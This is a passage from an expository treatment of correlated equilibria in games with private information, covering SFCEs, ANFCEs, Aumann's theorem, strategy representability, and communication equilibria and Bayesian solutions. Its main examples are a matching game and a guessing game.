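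A correlation device can arise without anyone designing it. In the encyclopedia entry *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games*, Forges explains Aumann's concept as a way to capture the correlation that becomes possible when players take account of their surroundings. For example, two bidders who read different newspapers before an auction may receive correlated signals without having agreed to anything.

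By the revelation principle, the device can send each player a plan instead of the signal that would have led her to adopt it. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that a mediator cannot do better by recommending random behaviour, such as "if your type is A, toss a coin", in two-player games where each player chooses a point from a convex set. A two-player Bayesian game has this form because a player's point lists the probability of each action for each of her types. The corners of the set are the plans that involve no randomness.

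The proof replaces each random recommendation with one of the plans it mixes, drawn with the probability the mixture assigns to it. A player who is recommended the plan $v$ does not know which random recommendation it came from. But $v$ was a best response after every recommendation that could have led to it, because a mixture is optimal only if each plan in it is optimal. Her new belief about the other player is an average of the beliefs she would have held after those recommendations, so $v$ is still a best response. A mediator who can only send messages and learns nothing about the types can therefore achieve exactly the SFCEs.

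In *Correlated equilibrium in games with type-dependent strategies*, Cotter (1991) defines an early version of the SFCE for games with very large sets of types or actions. Each player observes part of the state of the world and chooses an action on that basis. A "strategy correlated equilibrium" is a probability measure over the players' feasible strategies under which no player can do better by a feasible deviation. Unlike in a BNE, the strategies may be correlated.

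Cotter mainly studies what happens to these equilibria when the game changes slightly. If a sequence of games converges to a limit game, any sequence of strategy correlated equilibria of those games has a limit point that is a strategy correlated equilibrium of the limit game. This continuity property implies that strategy correlated equilibria exist, which is not obvious when Nash's theorem for finite games doesn't apply. An example by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber shows that a stronger form of continuity fails. The name has remained in use alongside "SFCE". In 2012, for example, Andreas Blume wrote about "strategy-correlated equilibria" in games where an informed sender advises a receiver.

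### The trouble with delivering one entry

It is harder to say who would run an ANFCE. Suppose the mediator seals the advice for each type of each player in a separate envelope. For an SFCE, the mediator gives each player all of her envelopes, whereas for an ANFCE each player must receive only the envelope for her own type.

Someone has to know player 1's type or be able to check it, because she could lie if asked. In the guessing game, type A could claim to be type B, open type B's envelope, learn player 2's action and earn 1. A communication equilibrium has to withstand such lies, and the target outcome is not a communication equilibrium.

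Fujii objects to the whole concept on this basis. The mediator must know the type profile to give each player only the advice for her realized type. But a mediator who knows the type profile has no reason to prepare plans in advance, and could choose the advice to suit the types, as in a Bayesian solution. In the matching game, this would raise the players' expected payoff to 1, whereas no ANFCE can give them more than 3/4. In slides from October 2025, Fujii describes the ANFCE as having "No realistic scenario involving a mediator".

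Fujii also partly defends the ANFCE, arguing that it is more natural than a communication equilibrium when the mediator can validate the players' reports. A tax office can ask for payslips, and an insurer can ask for a medical examination, so players cannot always lie about their types. On its own, though, this defence does not answer the main objection, because a mediator who has validated everyone's type could do more than an ANFCE allows.

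The defence works better if the people who check the types are not the ones who choose the advice. Suppose the mediator seals the envelopes before anyone's type is known and leaves each player's set with a different clerk. Each clerk inspects one player's documents, hands over the matching envelope and burns the rest, without speaking to the other clerks. Nobody can adapt one player's advice to another player's type, because nobody with access to the envelopes knows more than one type. The outcomes this arrangement can sustain are exactly the ANFCEs. It is fairly contrived and depends on the clerks not communicating, but it shows that types can be checked without bringing them all together in one place.

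A more ambitious reply is to do without the mediator. Players who learn from repeated play can reach an ANFCE with nobody advising them. There is also an older argument, starting from a theorem of Aumann's, that an observer should expect an ANFCE when rational players act on whatever they know.

### Aumann's theorem

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies. Aumann asks why a player should expect the others to play their equilibrium strategies. Answering that they expect her to play hers is circular. Her expectation would make sense if each player knew the others' strategies, but that is a strong assumption. His 1987 paper assumes only that players have beliefs about one another and act rationally on them.

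The model has a finite set of states of the world. A state settles everything that any player might be uncertain about, including which action each player takes. Each player has a prior probability distribution over the states and an information partition, which groups together the states that she cannot tell apart. The theorem has three premises:

1. All players have the same prior.
2. Each player knows which action she herself takes.
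3. At every state, each player's action maximizes her expected payoff given her information.

If players have a common prior, are Bayesian rational and know their own actions, the probability distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Forges (2023), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, reduces the premises to the first two, since hardly anyone would dispute the third.

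The proof starts with a deviation rule $\phi$ that depends only on the player's own action. Because she knows her own action, $\phi$ prescribes the same action at all the states in any one group of her partition. By the third premise, her actual action is at least as good for her as the one $\phi$ prescribes, given that the true state is in the group. Weighting these inequalities by the prior probabilities of their groups and adding them up gives the obedience inequality for $\phi$.

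Conversely, every correlated equilibrium arises in this way. The states are the recommended action profiles, the prior is the equilibrium distribution, and each player knows only her own action, without a mediator telling her. For the correlated equilibrium of the game of chicken in which each player's expected payoff is 5, there are three equally likely states: both yield, only player 1 dares, or only player 2 dares. If player 1 is yielding, she does not know whether player 2 is yielding too.

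Players do not need to randomize, either. At each state, each player takes a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. Aumann argues that players still choose freely even though the state specifies their actions, because the model describes the situation as seen by an outside observer who doesn't know in advance what they will choose. Each player must also take this outside view to some extent and consider signals she might have received but did not, just as players in a Bayesian game need plans for types they do not have.

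The theorem depends heavily on the common prior. Without it, each player's inequality holds only under her own prior, and there may be no single distribution that satisfies the inequalities for everyone. The third premise is also demanding, since it rules out mistakes at every state, however unlikely. Even when all three premises hold, the theorem doesn't select one of the many correlated equilibria a game may have, or explain where the players' information comes from. In chicken, it is consistent with the equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is 5 and with those in which one player always gives way.

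### The extension to private information

In 1993, Forges extended Aumann's theorem to Bayesian games. She used Harsanyi's model, with the players' types fixed in advance, to compare four definitions of correlated equilibrium from the literature. Only the agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium (ANFCE) fitted Aumann's framework, and she describes it as expressing Bayesian rationality when players have private information.

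The connection is easiest to see in the agent normal form, where Aumann's theorem applies directly. A state must now specify an action for every type of every player, including the types that chance does not select. The theorem assumes that all these types share a prior over the states, that chance draws the type profile independently of the state, and that each type knows its own action and chooses it optimally given its information. It implies that the distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium of the agent normal form, which is the definition of an ANFCE. The converse also holds, so every ANFCE can arise from rational play.

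The SFCE also follows from Aumann's theorem if one adds the premise that a player has the same information about the state whatever her type. She then knows her whole plan, and each entry in it is optimal given that same information, so the theorem applies to the strategic form. Rationality alone therefore does not favour one definition over the other. The choice depends on whether what a player knows about the others' actions can vary with her type.

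In the guessing game's target outcome, type B knows what player 2 is about to do, and type A does not. This is strange if A and B are two moods of the same person, who would presumably remember in one mood what she had found out in the other. It is ordinary if they are two different people, one of whom will be selected at random to play, because one of them may have a friend who knows player 2. The population interpretation of the agent normal form therefore gives the ANFCE a natural setting, though not one in which anybody designs the advice. Someone who wanted to bring about a particular ANFCE would still need a way to deliver the right envelopes.

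Without the premise that chance draws the types independently of the state, the players' actions could depend on one another's types in ways that no plans can reproduce. In the matching game, rational players might then win at all four type pairs. Neither would have any reason to change her action, but the outcome would not be an ANFCE. Assuming only that neither player's information reveals anything about the other's type would not rule this out, because even when the players always win, each player's action can look like a fair coin toss whatever the types are.

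The special status of the ANFCE also depends on treating the types in the original description of the game as fixed. Forges also studied a more general model that constructs the players' beliefs about the unknown facts and about one another's actions at the same time. In that model, a player's type is not given in advance, and the definitions she had compared become equivalent. The details of the 1993 paper call for some caution, because *Correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information revisited* (Forges, 2006) re-examined several of the definitions after a mistake in the earlier paper came to light. The derivation from the agent normal form does not depend on the 1993 paper, because it uses only Aumann's theorem and the independence of the types from the state.

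## Type-wise distributions and strategy representability

An SFCE or an ANFCE is a distribution over profiles of plans, from which the mediator draws without using the types. A communication equilibrium or a Bayesian solution instead gives, for each type profile, a distribution over the actions that the mediator recommends. We can only ask whether every ANFCE is a Bayesian solution if both have the same form, so Fujii converts distributions over plans into the second form by adding up probabilities. Some behaviour in the second form cannot come from any distribution over plans, and some can come from many different ones.

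### From plans to behaviour

A type-wise distribution $\pi$ gives, for each type profile $\theta$, the probability $\pi(\theta; a)$ that the players take the action profile $a$. Someone who recorded types and actions over many plays of the game could estimate $\pi$ for every type profile that occurs. They would never see a player's whole plan, because each play reveals only the action that the plan assigns to the player's realized type.

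Suppose that a mediator draws $s$ from $\sigma$ independently of the types, and everyone obeys. The resulting type-wise distribution is $\eta(\sigma)$, where

$$\eta(\sigma)(\theta; a) = \Pr_{s \sim \sigma}\big(s(\theta) = a\big) = \sum_{s :\, s(\theta) = a} \sigma(s).$$

In the guessing game's target outcome, for example, the mediator tosses a coin to choose between two profiles of plans. Applying $\eta$ gives two action pairs with probability 1/2 each for each type of player 1: (0, 1) and (0, 2) for type A, and (1, 1) and (2, 2) for type B.

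A type-wise distribution $\pi$ is strategy-representable if $\pi = \eta(\sigma)$ for some distribution $\sigma$ over plans, which means a mediator could produce $\pi$ without knowing anyone's type. If every player has only one type, a plan is just an action, so $\eta$ is the identity and every distribution is representable.

With more types, counting dimensions shows that $\eta$ misses some type-wise distributions and loses some of the information in $\sigma$. The matching game has 16 profiles of plans, so specifying $\sigma$ takes 15 numbers. Specifying a type-wise distribution takes 12, three for each of the four type pairs. A representable one needs only 8: the probability that each type of each player plays 1 (four numbers) and the probability that both players play 1 at each type pair (four more). The map therefore sends a 15-dimensional set onto an 8-dimensional subset of a 12-dimensional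 set.

The missing dimensions arise because a plan for player 1 has entries only for her own types, so no plan can make her copy player 2's type. In any representable distribution, the probability that a player takes an action can depend on her own type but not on anyone else's. This condition, called belief invariance, is necessary for representability, but the matching game shows that it is not sufficient.

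### Why plans cannot always win the matching game

In the matching game, the actions must agree unless both players have type 1, in which case they must differ. Under the type-wise distribution that always wins, the players take each pair of actions with these probabilities:

| Types | Both play 0 | 1 plays 0, 2 plays 1 | 1 plays 1, 2 plays 0 | Both play 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
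| **(0, 1)** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **(1, 0)** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **(1, 1)** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each player plays 0 half the time at every type pair, so neither player's action depends on the other's type. Fujii uses this table as an example of a type-wise distribution that is not strategy-representable.

To prove it, let player 1's plan be $(x_0, x_1)$ and player 2's plan be $(y_0, y_1)$, where each entry is 0 or 1 and the subscript is the type. Two actions agree when their sum is even and differ when it is odd, so winning at all four type pairs would require

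$$x_0 + y_0 \text{ even}, \quad x_0 + y_1 \text{ even}, \quad x_1 + y_0 \text{ even}, \quad x_1 + y_1 \text{ odd}.$$

If all four conditions held, the four sums would add up to an odd number. But each entry appears in exactly two of the sums, so their total is $2(x_0 + x_1 + y_0 + y_1)$, which is even. Each failed condition changes the parity of the total, so the number of failures must be odd. Every profile of plans therefore wins at either three type pairs or one.

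Since the four type pairs are equally likely, each of these profiles wins with probability 3/4 or 1/4. A mediator who draws plans at random only averages over these profiles, so no distribution over plans can win more than 3/4 of the time. The always-winning distribution is therefore not representable. The upper bound of 3/4 on the probability of winning is what physicists call a Bell inequality.

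A mediator can reach this maximum while each player takes each action with probability 1/2. Under eight of the 16 profiles, the players win at three type pairs. Reversing both entries of player 2's plan in these profiles gives the other eight, under which the players win at one. Each type pair is the losing one for two of the eight better profiles, so if the mediator picks among those eight with equal probability, the players win with probability 3/4 at every type pair. This distribution is an SFCE because no deviation can lead to plans under which the players win more often.

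The figure of 3/4 comes from the uniform prior. With a different prior, the best plans lose only at the least likely type pair, so their probability of winning is one minus that pair's probability. Whether a type-wise distribution is representable doesn't depend on the prior, even when some type profiles have probability zero. If the players never both had type 1, they could always win by playing 0, yet the table above would still not be representable because of its last row. Changing that row would make the table representable without affecting honest play. But if the mediator relies on reports, the row still matters, because a player who lies about her type could make the mediator use it.

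### The strategy representability gap

The matching game's ceiling is a case of what Fujii, in *The power of mediators*, calls the strategy representability gap. Let $v_{SW}(\theta; a)$ be social welfare when the types are $\theta$ and the actions are $a$. The gap is the ratio

$$\frac{\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\big[v_{SW}(\theta; s(\theta))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\big[\max_{a}\, v_{SW}(\theta; a)\big]}.$$

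The numerator is the most welfare that plans can produce, and the denominator is the most that someone who saw all the types and controlled all the actions could produce. The ratio is 1 when plans lose no welfare, and it falls as the loss grows. If welfare in the matching game is the sum of the two payoffs, the ratio is $1.5/2 = 3/4$. Incentives don't affect the ratio, because both the numerator and the denominator are calculated for players who do as they are told.

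The ratio can be far lower. Another of Fujii's examples has $n$ players, and chance picks integers $k$ and $b$ independently and uniformly from $0$ to $n-1$. Player $i$'s type is the remainder when $ki + b$ is divided by $n$. Each player names an integer from $0$ to $n-1$, and welfare is the number of players who name $k$.

A single type gives no information about $k$, because adding the random number $b$ makes every remainder equally likely whatever $k$ is. Each player therefore names $k$ with probability $1/n$, however the mediator correlates the players' plans, and on average one player succeeds. But the types of players 1 and 2 differ by $k$ modulo $n$, so a mediator who knew both could tell everyone the answer. Welfare would then be $n$, so plans achieve only $1/n$ of the possible welfare.

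### Different plans, same behaviour

The map $\eta$ also sends different distributions over plans to the same behaviour. Fujii illustrates this with the earlier four-row example, in which player 1 has two equally likely types and earns 1 for matching player 2's action. The last two columns below give two distributions, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, over the eight possible profiles of plans. Under $\sigma$, the mediator tosses a separate coin for each of the three entries, and under $\sigma'$, it uses the four-row table.

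| Player 1, first type | Player 1, second type | Player 2 | $\sigma$ | $\sigma'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Adding the probabilities of the rows that agree in the first and third columns gives the distribution of action pairs when player 1 has her first type. Each of the four pairs has probability 1/4 under both $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$. Doing the same with the second and third columns gives the same result for her second type, so $\eta(\sigma) = \eta(\sigma')$.

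Yet $\sigma$ is an SFCE and $\sigma'$ is not, because under $\sigma'$ player 1 can work out player 2's action by comparing her two entries. $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ differ in how her two entries vary together, and $\eta$ does not record this because she never has both types at once.

These are only two of the distributions that lead to this behaviour. Let $c_0$ be the probability that player 1's two entries are equal when player 2's action is 0, and $c_1$ the same probability when player 2's action is 1. The behaviour requires each entry to be a fair coin toss given player 2's action, but $c_0$ and $c_1$ can each take any value from 0 to 1. Coin tosses give $c_0 = c_1 = 1/2$, and the four-row table gives $c_0 = 1$ and $c_1 = 0$.

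If player 1 checks whether her entries are equal and then makes the likelier guess, she matches player 2 with probability

$$\tfrac12 \max(c_0, c_1) + \tfrac12 \max(1 - c_0,\, 1 - c_1) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|c_0 - c_1|.$$

Obeying gives her 1/2, so she can gain $|c_0 - c_1|/2$ by disobeying. The distributions that produce this behaviour form a square. Every point in the square is an ANFCE, and the SFCEs are the points on the diagonal where $c_0 = c_1$.

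### What can be tested from behaviour

It is no accident that the whole square consists of ANFCEs. In an ANFCE, a player's deviation can depend only on her type and the action recommended to that type. Her payoff from any such deviation depends on the actions $s(\theta)$, and not on the rest of the plans. For every deviation $\phi$ and type profile $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i(\theta; \phi(\theta_i, s_i(\theta_i)), s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta)}\big[v_i(\theta; \phi(\theta_i, a_i), a_{-i})\big] \quad \text{when } \pi = \eta(\sigma).$$

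Substituting this into the definition gives Fujii's characterization. A type-wise distribution $\pi$ comes from an ANFCE exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. It is strategy-representable.
2. It is obedient: for every player $i$ and every function $\phi : \Theta_i \times A_i \to A_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta)}\big[v_i(\theta; a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta)}\big[v_i(\theta; \phi(\theta_i, a_i), a_{-i})\big].$$

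If $\pi$ comes from an ANFCE, both conditions follow. Conversely, if $\pi$ is representable and obedient, some $\sigma$ produces it, and obedience makes $\sigma$ an ANFCE. Since this argument works for any $\sigma$ that produces $\pi$, either all the distributions over plans that produce the same $\pi$ are ANFCEs or none of them are. The same proof covers approximate equilibria if $\epsilon$ is subtracted from the right-hand side.

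Neither obedience nor strategy representability implies the other. The always-winning distribution in the matching game is obedient, because no player can do better than winning every time, but it is not representable. Always playing 1 in a game that rewards each player only for playing 0 is representable but not obedient. The definition of a Bayesian solution requires obedience but not representability, so Fujii's slides describe the step from ANFCEs to Bayesian solutions as removing strategy representability.

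SFCEs have no such test based on $\pi$ and a single $\sigma$ that produces it. A behaviour comes from an SFCE if at least one of the distributions over plans that produce it is an SFCE, so when one fails, another may still be an SFCE. In the four-row example, someone who tried only $\sigma'$ would wrongly conclude that no SFCE produces the behaviour. In the guessing game, failure is conclusive because only one distribution over plans produces the target outcome.

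With enough data on types and actions, and knowledge of the payoffs, an outside observer could tell whether the players' behaviour was consistent with an ANFCE. If it was, the mediator's actual plans would also be an ANFCE. The observer could also tell whether *some* SFCE would produce the behaviour, but not whether the mediator had used one, because every point in the square produces the same data.

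### Mixtures of independent play

There is another way to describe the representable distributions, which doesn't mention plans. A type-wise product distribution describes players who choose independently, each according to their own type:

$$\pi(\theta; a) = \prod_{i \in N} \pi_{i,\theta_i}(a_i).$$

Fujii proves that a type-wise distribution is strategy-representable if and only if it is a finite mixture of these. That is, there are type-wise product distributions $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^T$ and probabilities $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$ such that

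$$\pi(\theta; a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t\, \pi^t(\theta; a) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } a.$$

For one direction, suppose $\pi = \eta(\sigma)$. If the players follow a fixed profile of plans $s$, each type takes one action with certainty. This is a special case of independent choice, so the resulting distribution $\pi^s$ is a type-wise product distribution. Then $\pi$ is the mixture of the distributions $\pi^s$ with weights $\sigma(s)$, and the mixture is finite because there are finitely many plans.

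Conversely, let $\pi = \sum_t \lambda_t \pi^t$ be a mixture. As in the equivalence proof for BNE, drawing an action separately for every type of every player turns each component $\pi^t$ into a distribution $\sigma^t$ over plans. At any type profile, only the actions drawn for the types that occurred matter, so $\eta(\sigma^t) = \pi^t$. Let $\sigma = \sum_t \lambda_t \sigma^t$. Because $\eta$ is linear, $\eta(\sigma) = \sum_t \lambda_t \pi^t = \pi$, so $\pi$ is representable.

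The weights $\lambda_t$ must be the same at every type profile. Without this requirement the theorem would be false, because any distribution over actions is a mixture of fixed action profiles. For instance, each row of the always-winning table puts probability 1/2 on each of two action pairs. The parity proof shows that no single set of weights and components can produce all four rows.

The components need not be equilibria. For example, the correlated equilibrium of chicken that gives each player an expected payoff of 5 mixes three outcomes, and in one of them both players yield, although either would gain by daring instead. The theorem describes which behaviour is possible, not whether players have an incentive to obey their recommendations.

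The theorem is most useful when there is no mediator. If players repeat a Bayesian game and choose independently in each round, their behaviour in any one round is a type-wise product distribution. Their average behaviour over $T$ rounds is a mixture of these distributions with weights $1/T$, so it is representable however the players adjust from round to round. Fujii's results on learning rely on this.

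### Checking representability with a linear program

Given a type-wise distribution $\pi$, one can test whether it is representable by looking for a suitable $\sigma$. The unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(s)$, one for each profile of plans, and they must satisfy

$$\sum_{s :\, s(\theta) = a} \sigma(s) = \pi(\theta; a) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } a, \qquad \sigma(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s.$$

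The probabilities in $\pi(\theta)$ sum to 1, so the equations imply that those in $\sigma$ do too. Finding $\sigma$ is a linear program with no objective, and $\pi$ is representable exactly when the program has a solution.

The difficulty is its size. There are $\prod_i |A_i|^{|\Theta_i|}$ unknowns, so the number grows exponentially with the number of types. For two players with two actions each, the program grows as follows:

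| Types per player | Unknowns | Equations | Profiles of plans needed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 100 | 36 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 121 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,600 | 441 |

The last column is much smaller because many of the equations are redundant. By the dimension count used for the matching game, the representable distributions for two players with $m$ types and two actions each lie in a space of $(m+1)^2 - 1$ dimensions. Carathéodory's theorem states that a point in the convex hull of a set in $d$ dimensions is a mixture of at most $d + 1$ points of the set. A mediator can therefore produce any representable behaviour with at most $(m+1)^2$ profiles of plans. If the behaviour comes from an ANFCE, this shorter list is also an ANFCE. If it comes from an SFCE, the shorter list may not be an SFCE, since having fewer profiles may make each plan more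 revealing.

When the program has no solution, linear programming duality provides a common-interest game that proves it. The game has the same types and actions, and in it $\pi$ gives the players a higher expected payoff than any profile of plans does. For the always-winning distribution, the matching game is such a game, because the distribution yields 1 and plans yield at most 3/4. So a type-wise distribution is representable exactly when no common-interest game with the same types and actions gives it a higher expected payoff than the best profile of plans.

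Checking one such game requires trying only player 1's plans, because once a plan is fixed, player 2 can choose the best action for each type separately. With ten types, this means trying 1,024 plans instead of about a million pairs, although the number of plans still doubles with each additional type.

An efficient test for representability in all cases is unlikely to exist. Given any graph, consider a game in which each player's type is a vertex and each player chooses one of two actions. The players receive a large payoff for choosing the same action when they have the same vertex, and a small payoff for choosing different actions when their vertices are adjacent. If the first payoff is large enough, the best strategies are identical and divide the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Finding this division is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. An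 efficient test for representability would yield an efficient way to solve it, because an efficient membership test for a convex set can be turned into an efficient method for optimizing over that set.

If only player 1 has more than one type, $\pi$ is representable whenever the other players' joint distribution of actions is the same for all of player 1's types. The mediator can draw the others' actions first, then draw an action for each of player 1's types from $\pi$'s conditional distribution given that type and those actions. The guessing game and the four-row example both meet this condition, so neither needs a linear program.

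Testing for equilibrium also requires the obedience inequalities to hold. For an ANFCE, these are few and apply directly to $\pi$, so almost all the computation is in checking representability. For an SFCE, they apply to the unknown $\sigma$, and their number also grows exponentially with the number of types.

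## Communication equilibria and Bayesian solutions

A mediator who draws plans without knowing anyone's type cannot make the players win the matching game more than three times in four. To do better, the mediator has to give advice that depends on the types. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator asks the players for their types and they may lie, whereas in a Bayesian solution the mediator already knows the types, so they cannot lie.

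### Report, recommendation, action

Roger Myerson defined communication equilibrium in 1982, and Françoise Forges extended it in 1986 to games with several stages. When players act only once, it works like this:

1. Chance draws $\theta$ from the prior, and each player $i$ learns $\theta_i$.
2. Each player privately reports a type to the mediator, which may or may not be the true one.
3. The mediator draws an action profile $a$ from $\pi(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ is the reported type profile, and privately tells each player $i$ only $a_i$.
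4. Each player chooses an action, which may or may not be the recommended one.

The mediator's rule $\pi$ is a type-wise distribution, and it need not be strategy-representable. It is a communication equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every pair of functions $\psi : \Theta_i \to \Theta_i$ and $\phi : \Theta_i \times A_i \to A_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta)}\big[v_i(\theta; a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\psi(\theta_i),\, \theta_{-i})}\big[v_i(\theta; \phi(\theta_i, a_i), a_{-i})\big].$$

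A player of type $\theta_i$ reports $\psi(\theta_i)$, hears the advice $a_i$ and plays $\phi(\theta_i, a_i)$, so $\psi$ is a rule for lying and $\phi$ is a rule for disobeying. Her payoff still depends on her true type, but the lie changes the distribution from which the mediator draws everyone's advice. She may therefore lie to influence what the other players do or to learn what they will do. For example, a driver might get everyone else a red light by falsely claiming to be rushing to hospital.

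If $\psi$ always gives the true type, the inequality reduces to obedience. If $\phi$ always gives the recommended action, the inequality means that no player gains by misreporting their type and then following the recommendation. Carbonell-Nicolau (2021), in *Equilibria in infinite games of incomplete information*, also lets players randomize over their reports and actions. In finite games this makes no difference, because the payoff from a random deviation is an average of the payoffs from deterministic ones.

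The condition can also be checked one type at a time. For every player $i$, true type $\theta_i$ and reported type $\theta_i'$, it requires

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \rho(\theta) \sum_{a} \pi(\theta; a)\, v_i(\theta; a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_i} \max_{a_i'} \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \sum_{a_{-i}} \rho(\theta)\, \pi(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}; a)\, v_i(\theta; a_i', a_{-i}).$$

The left-hand side is what type $\theta_i$ contributes to the player's expected payoff if she is honest and obedient. The right-hand side is what that type contributes if she reports $\theta_i'$ and then chooses her best response to each recommendation. Each inequality with a maximum is equivalent to finitely many linear ones, so the communication equilibria of a game form a convex set.

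By another version of the revelation principle, a mediator who only asks for types and recommends actions can achieve any equilibrium outcome that a more general communication device can. Suppose the players are in equilibrium using a device that accepts and sends messages of any kind. A new mediator can ask for their types, work out what each player would have sent to the old device, run the device, and turn its replies into actions. Lying to the new mediator has the same effect as copying another type's messages to the old device, which could not have benefited the player because the original play was an equilibrium.

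In repeated games, a single exchange with the device may not be enough. Forges studies devices that take an input from each player before every stage and send each player a private output. Forges also studies "autonomous" devices, which send outputs but take no inputs.

### Lying in order to learn

Checking separately that no player gains by lying and that no player gains by disobeying is not enough, as a small change to the guessing game shows. Suppose that type B of player 1 now earns 1/2 for picking the number that player 2 does not pick and 0 otherwise, while the other payoffs stay the same. The mediator tosses a coin to choose player 2's number, recommends 0 to type A, and recommends the number player 2 will not pick to type B.

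Type B always earns 1/2, the most that type B can get. Type A has four options worth comparing:

| Type A reports | Type A then plays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, as advised | 1/2 |
| A | 1 or 2, as a guess | 1/2 |
| B | the recommended number | 0 |
| B | the other number | 1 |

A player gains nothing by disobeying without lying, and a type A who lies but then obeys loses the entire payoff. But a type A who lies learns which number player 2 will not pick, and can then disobey and play the other one. A definition that tested the two deviations separately would wrongly accept this outcome as an equilibrium.

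A player's only motive for lying about her type can be to get more informative advice. In an example from Carbonell-Nicolau, each player has two actions and two equally likely types, and types don't affect payoffs. Player 1 earns 2 if the actions match and 1 if they don't, while player 2 always earns 1. A coin toss decides player 2's action. Player 1 is advised to match that action if her type is 0, and to play one fixed action if her type is 1.

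Player 1 then expects 2 as type 0 and 3/2 as type 1, or 7/4 on average. Type 1 gains nothing by disobeying, because she cannot learn anything about the coin from constant advice. But she can match every time by reporting type 0, which raises the average to 2. Carbonell-Nicolau uses the example to show that an outcome can be a correlated equilibrium under a definition by Maxwell Stinchcombe without being a communication equilibrium.

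### Advice and binding decisions

Mechanism design also asks players to report their types, but there the mediator's decision is binding. In Fujii's illustration, two bidders bid 10 and 20 yen, the auctioneer decides that the higher bidder pays 20 and the other pays nothing, and both must comply.

Let $y(\theta)$ be the outcome that a mechanism imposes when the reports are $\theta$, and let $U_i$ be player $i$'s payoff. Truthfulness then requires

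$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(y(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_i(y(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big]$$

for every true type $\theta_i$ and every report $\theta_i'$. There is no $\phi$ in this condition, because a player who lies is stuck with the outcome that her lie produces. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give this condition and add that Myerson's more general version leaves some parts of the outcome under the players' control. An employer can fix a worker's pay by contract, for instance, but may only be able to advise the worker how hard to work.

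In the modified guessing game, type A would have no reason to lie to a mediator who could enforce actions. If she claimed to be type B, she would have to play the number that misses, and would earn 0. In the original game, enforcement would not help. Type B is told to match player 2, which is what type A wants to do, so type A would lie even if the instruction were binding.

### A mediator who already knows the types

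A type-wise distribution $\pi$ is a Bayesian solution if it is obedient. For every player $i$, every type $\theta_i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \sum_{a_{-i}} \rho(\theta)\,\pi(\theta; a)\,\big[v_i(\theta; a_i, a_{-i}) - v_i(\theta; a_i', a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The sum runs over the other players' types as well as their actions because the advice may carry information about both.

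This definition suits cases where types leave a record that the players cannot alter. For example, a bank supervisor may have inspected every bank's books, and an air traffic controller can see each aircraft's position on radar. The definition suits a bidder's private valuation much less well, since usually only the bidder can observe it.

A mediator who knows the players' types still does not control their actions. In chicken there are no types to learn, yet no mediator can get both players to yield every time, because each would gain by daring when the other yields.

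Many real cases fall between an unchecked report and a known type, and *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types* covers these. One way to model them is to give each type $\theta_i$ a set $M_i(\theta_i)$ of types it can claim to be, always including $\theta_i$ itself, and to consider only lies with $\psi(\theta_i) \in M_i(\theta_i)$. The result is a communication equilibrium if every type can make every claim, and a Bayesian solution if every type can claim only the truth.

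Verifying only some claims about types can be enough to achieve an outcome. In the guessing game, suppose that type B holds a certificate that type A lacks, and that the mediator gives type B's advice only to someone who shows it. Type A can then no longer pose as type B. Type B could still pose as type A by hiding the certificate, but she would do worse because she would hear only "0". The target outcome can therefore be achieved even though the mediator cannot verify a claim to be type A.

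A Bayesian solution can also describe players who have no mediator. The players' behaviour is a Bayesian solution if Aumann's three premises hold, each state specifies every player's type and action, and each player knows her own type. This derivation does not require the types to be drawn independently of the players' plans, whereas the derivation of the ANFCE does.

### The two small games again

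In the matching game, a mediator who hears the types can toss a coin to choose between the two winning pairs of actions. Both players then get a payoff of 1, the highest in the game, so neither can gain by lying about their type or disobeying the mediator. The distribution in which the players always win is therefore both a communication equilibrium and a Bayesian solution.

Lying lowers a player's chance of winning. Suppose that player 1 has type 0 but reports type 1. The mediator still correctly recommends matching actions if player 2 has type 0, but wrongly recommends different actions if player 2 has type 1. Player 1 cannot tell which case she is in, so she wins half the time whether she obeys or not. A player of type 1 who reports type 0 also wins only half the time.

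The same reasoning applies whenever all players have identical payoffs. If the mediator recommends the best action profile at every type profile, any deviation leads to an action profile that is no better for anyone, so players have no reason to mislead the mediator.

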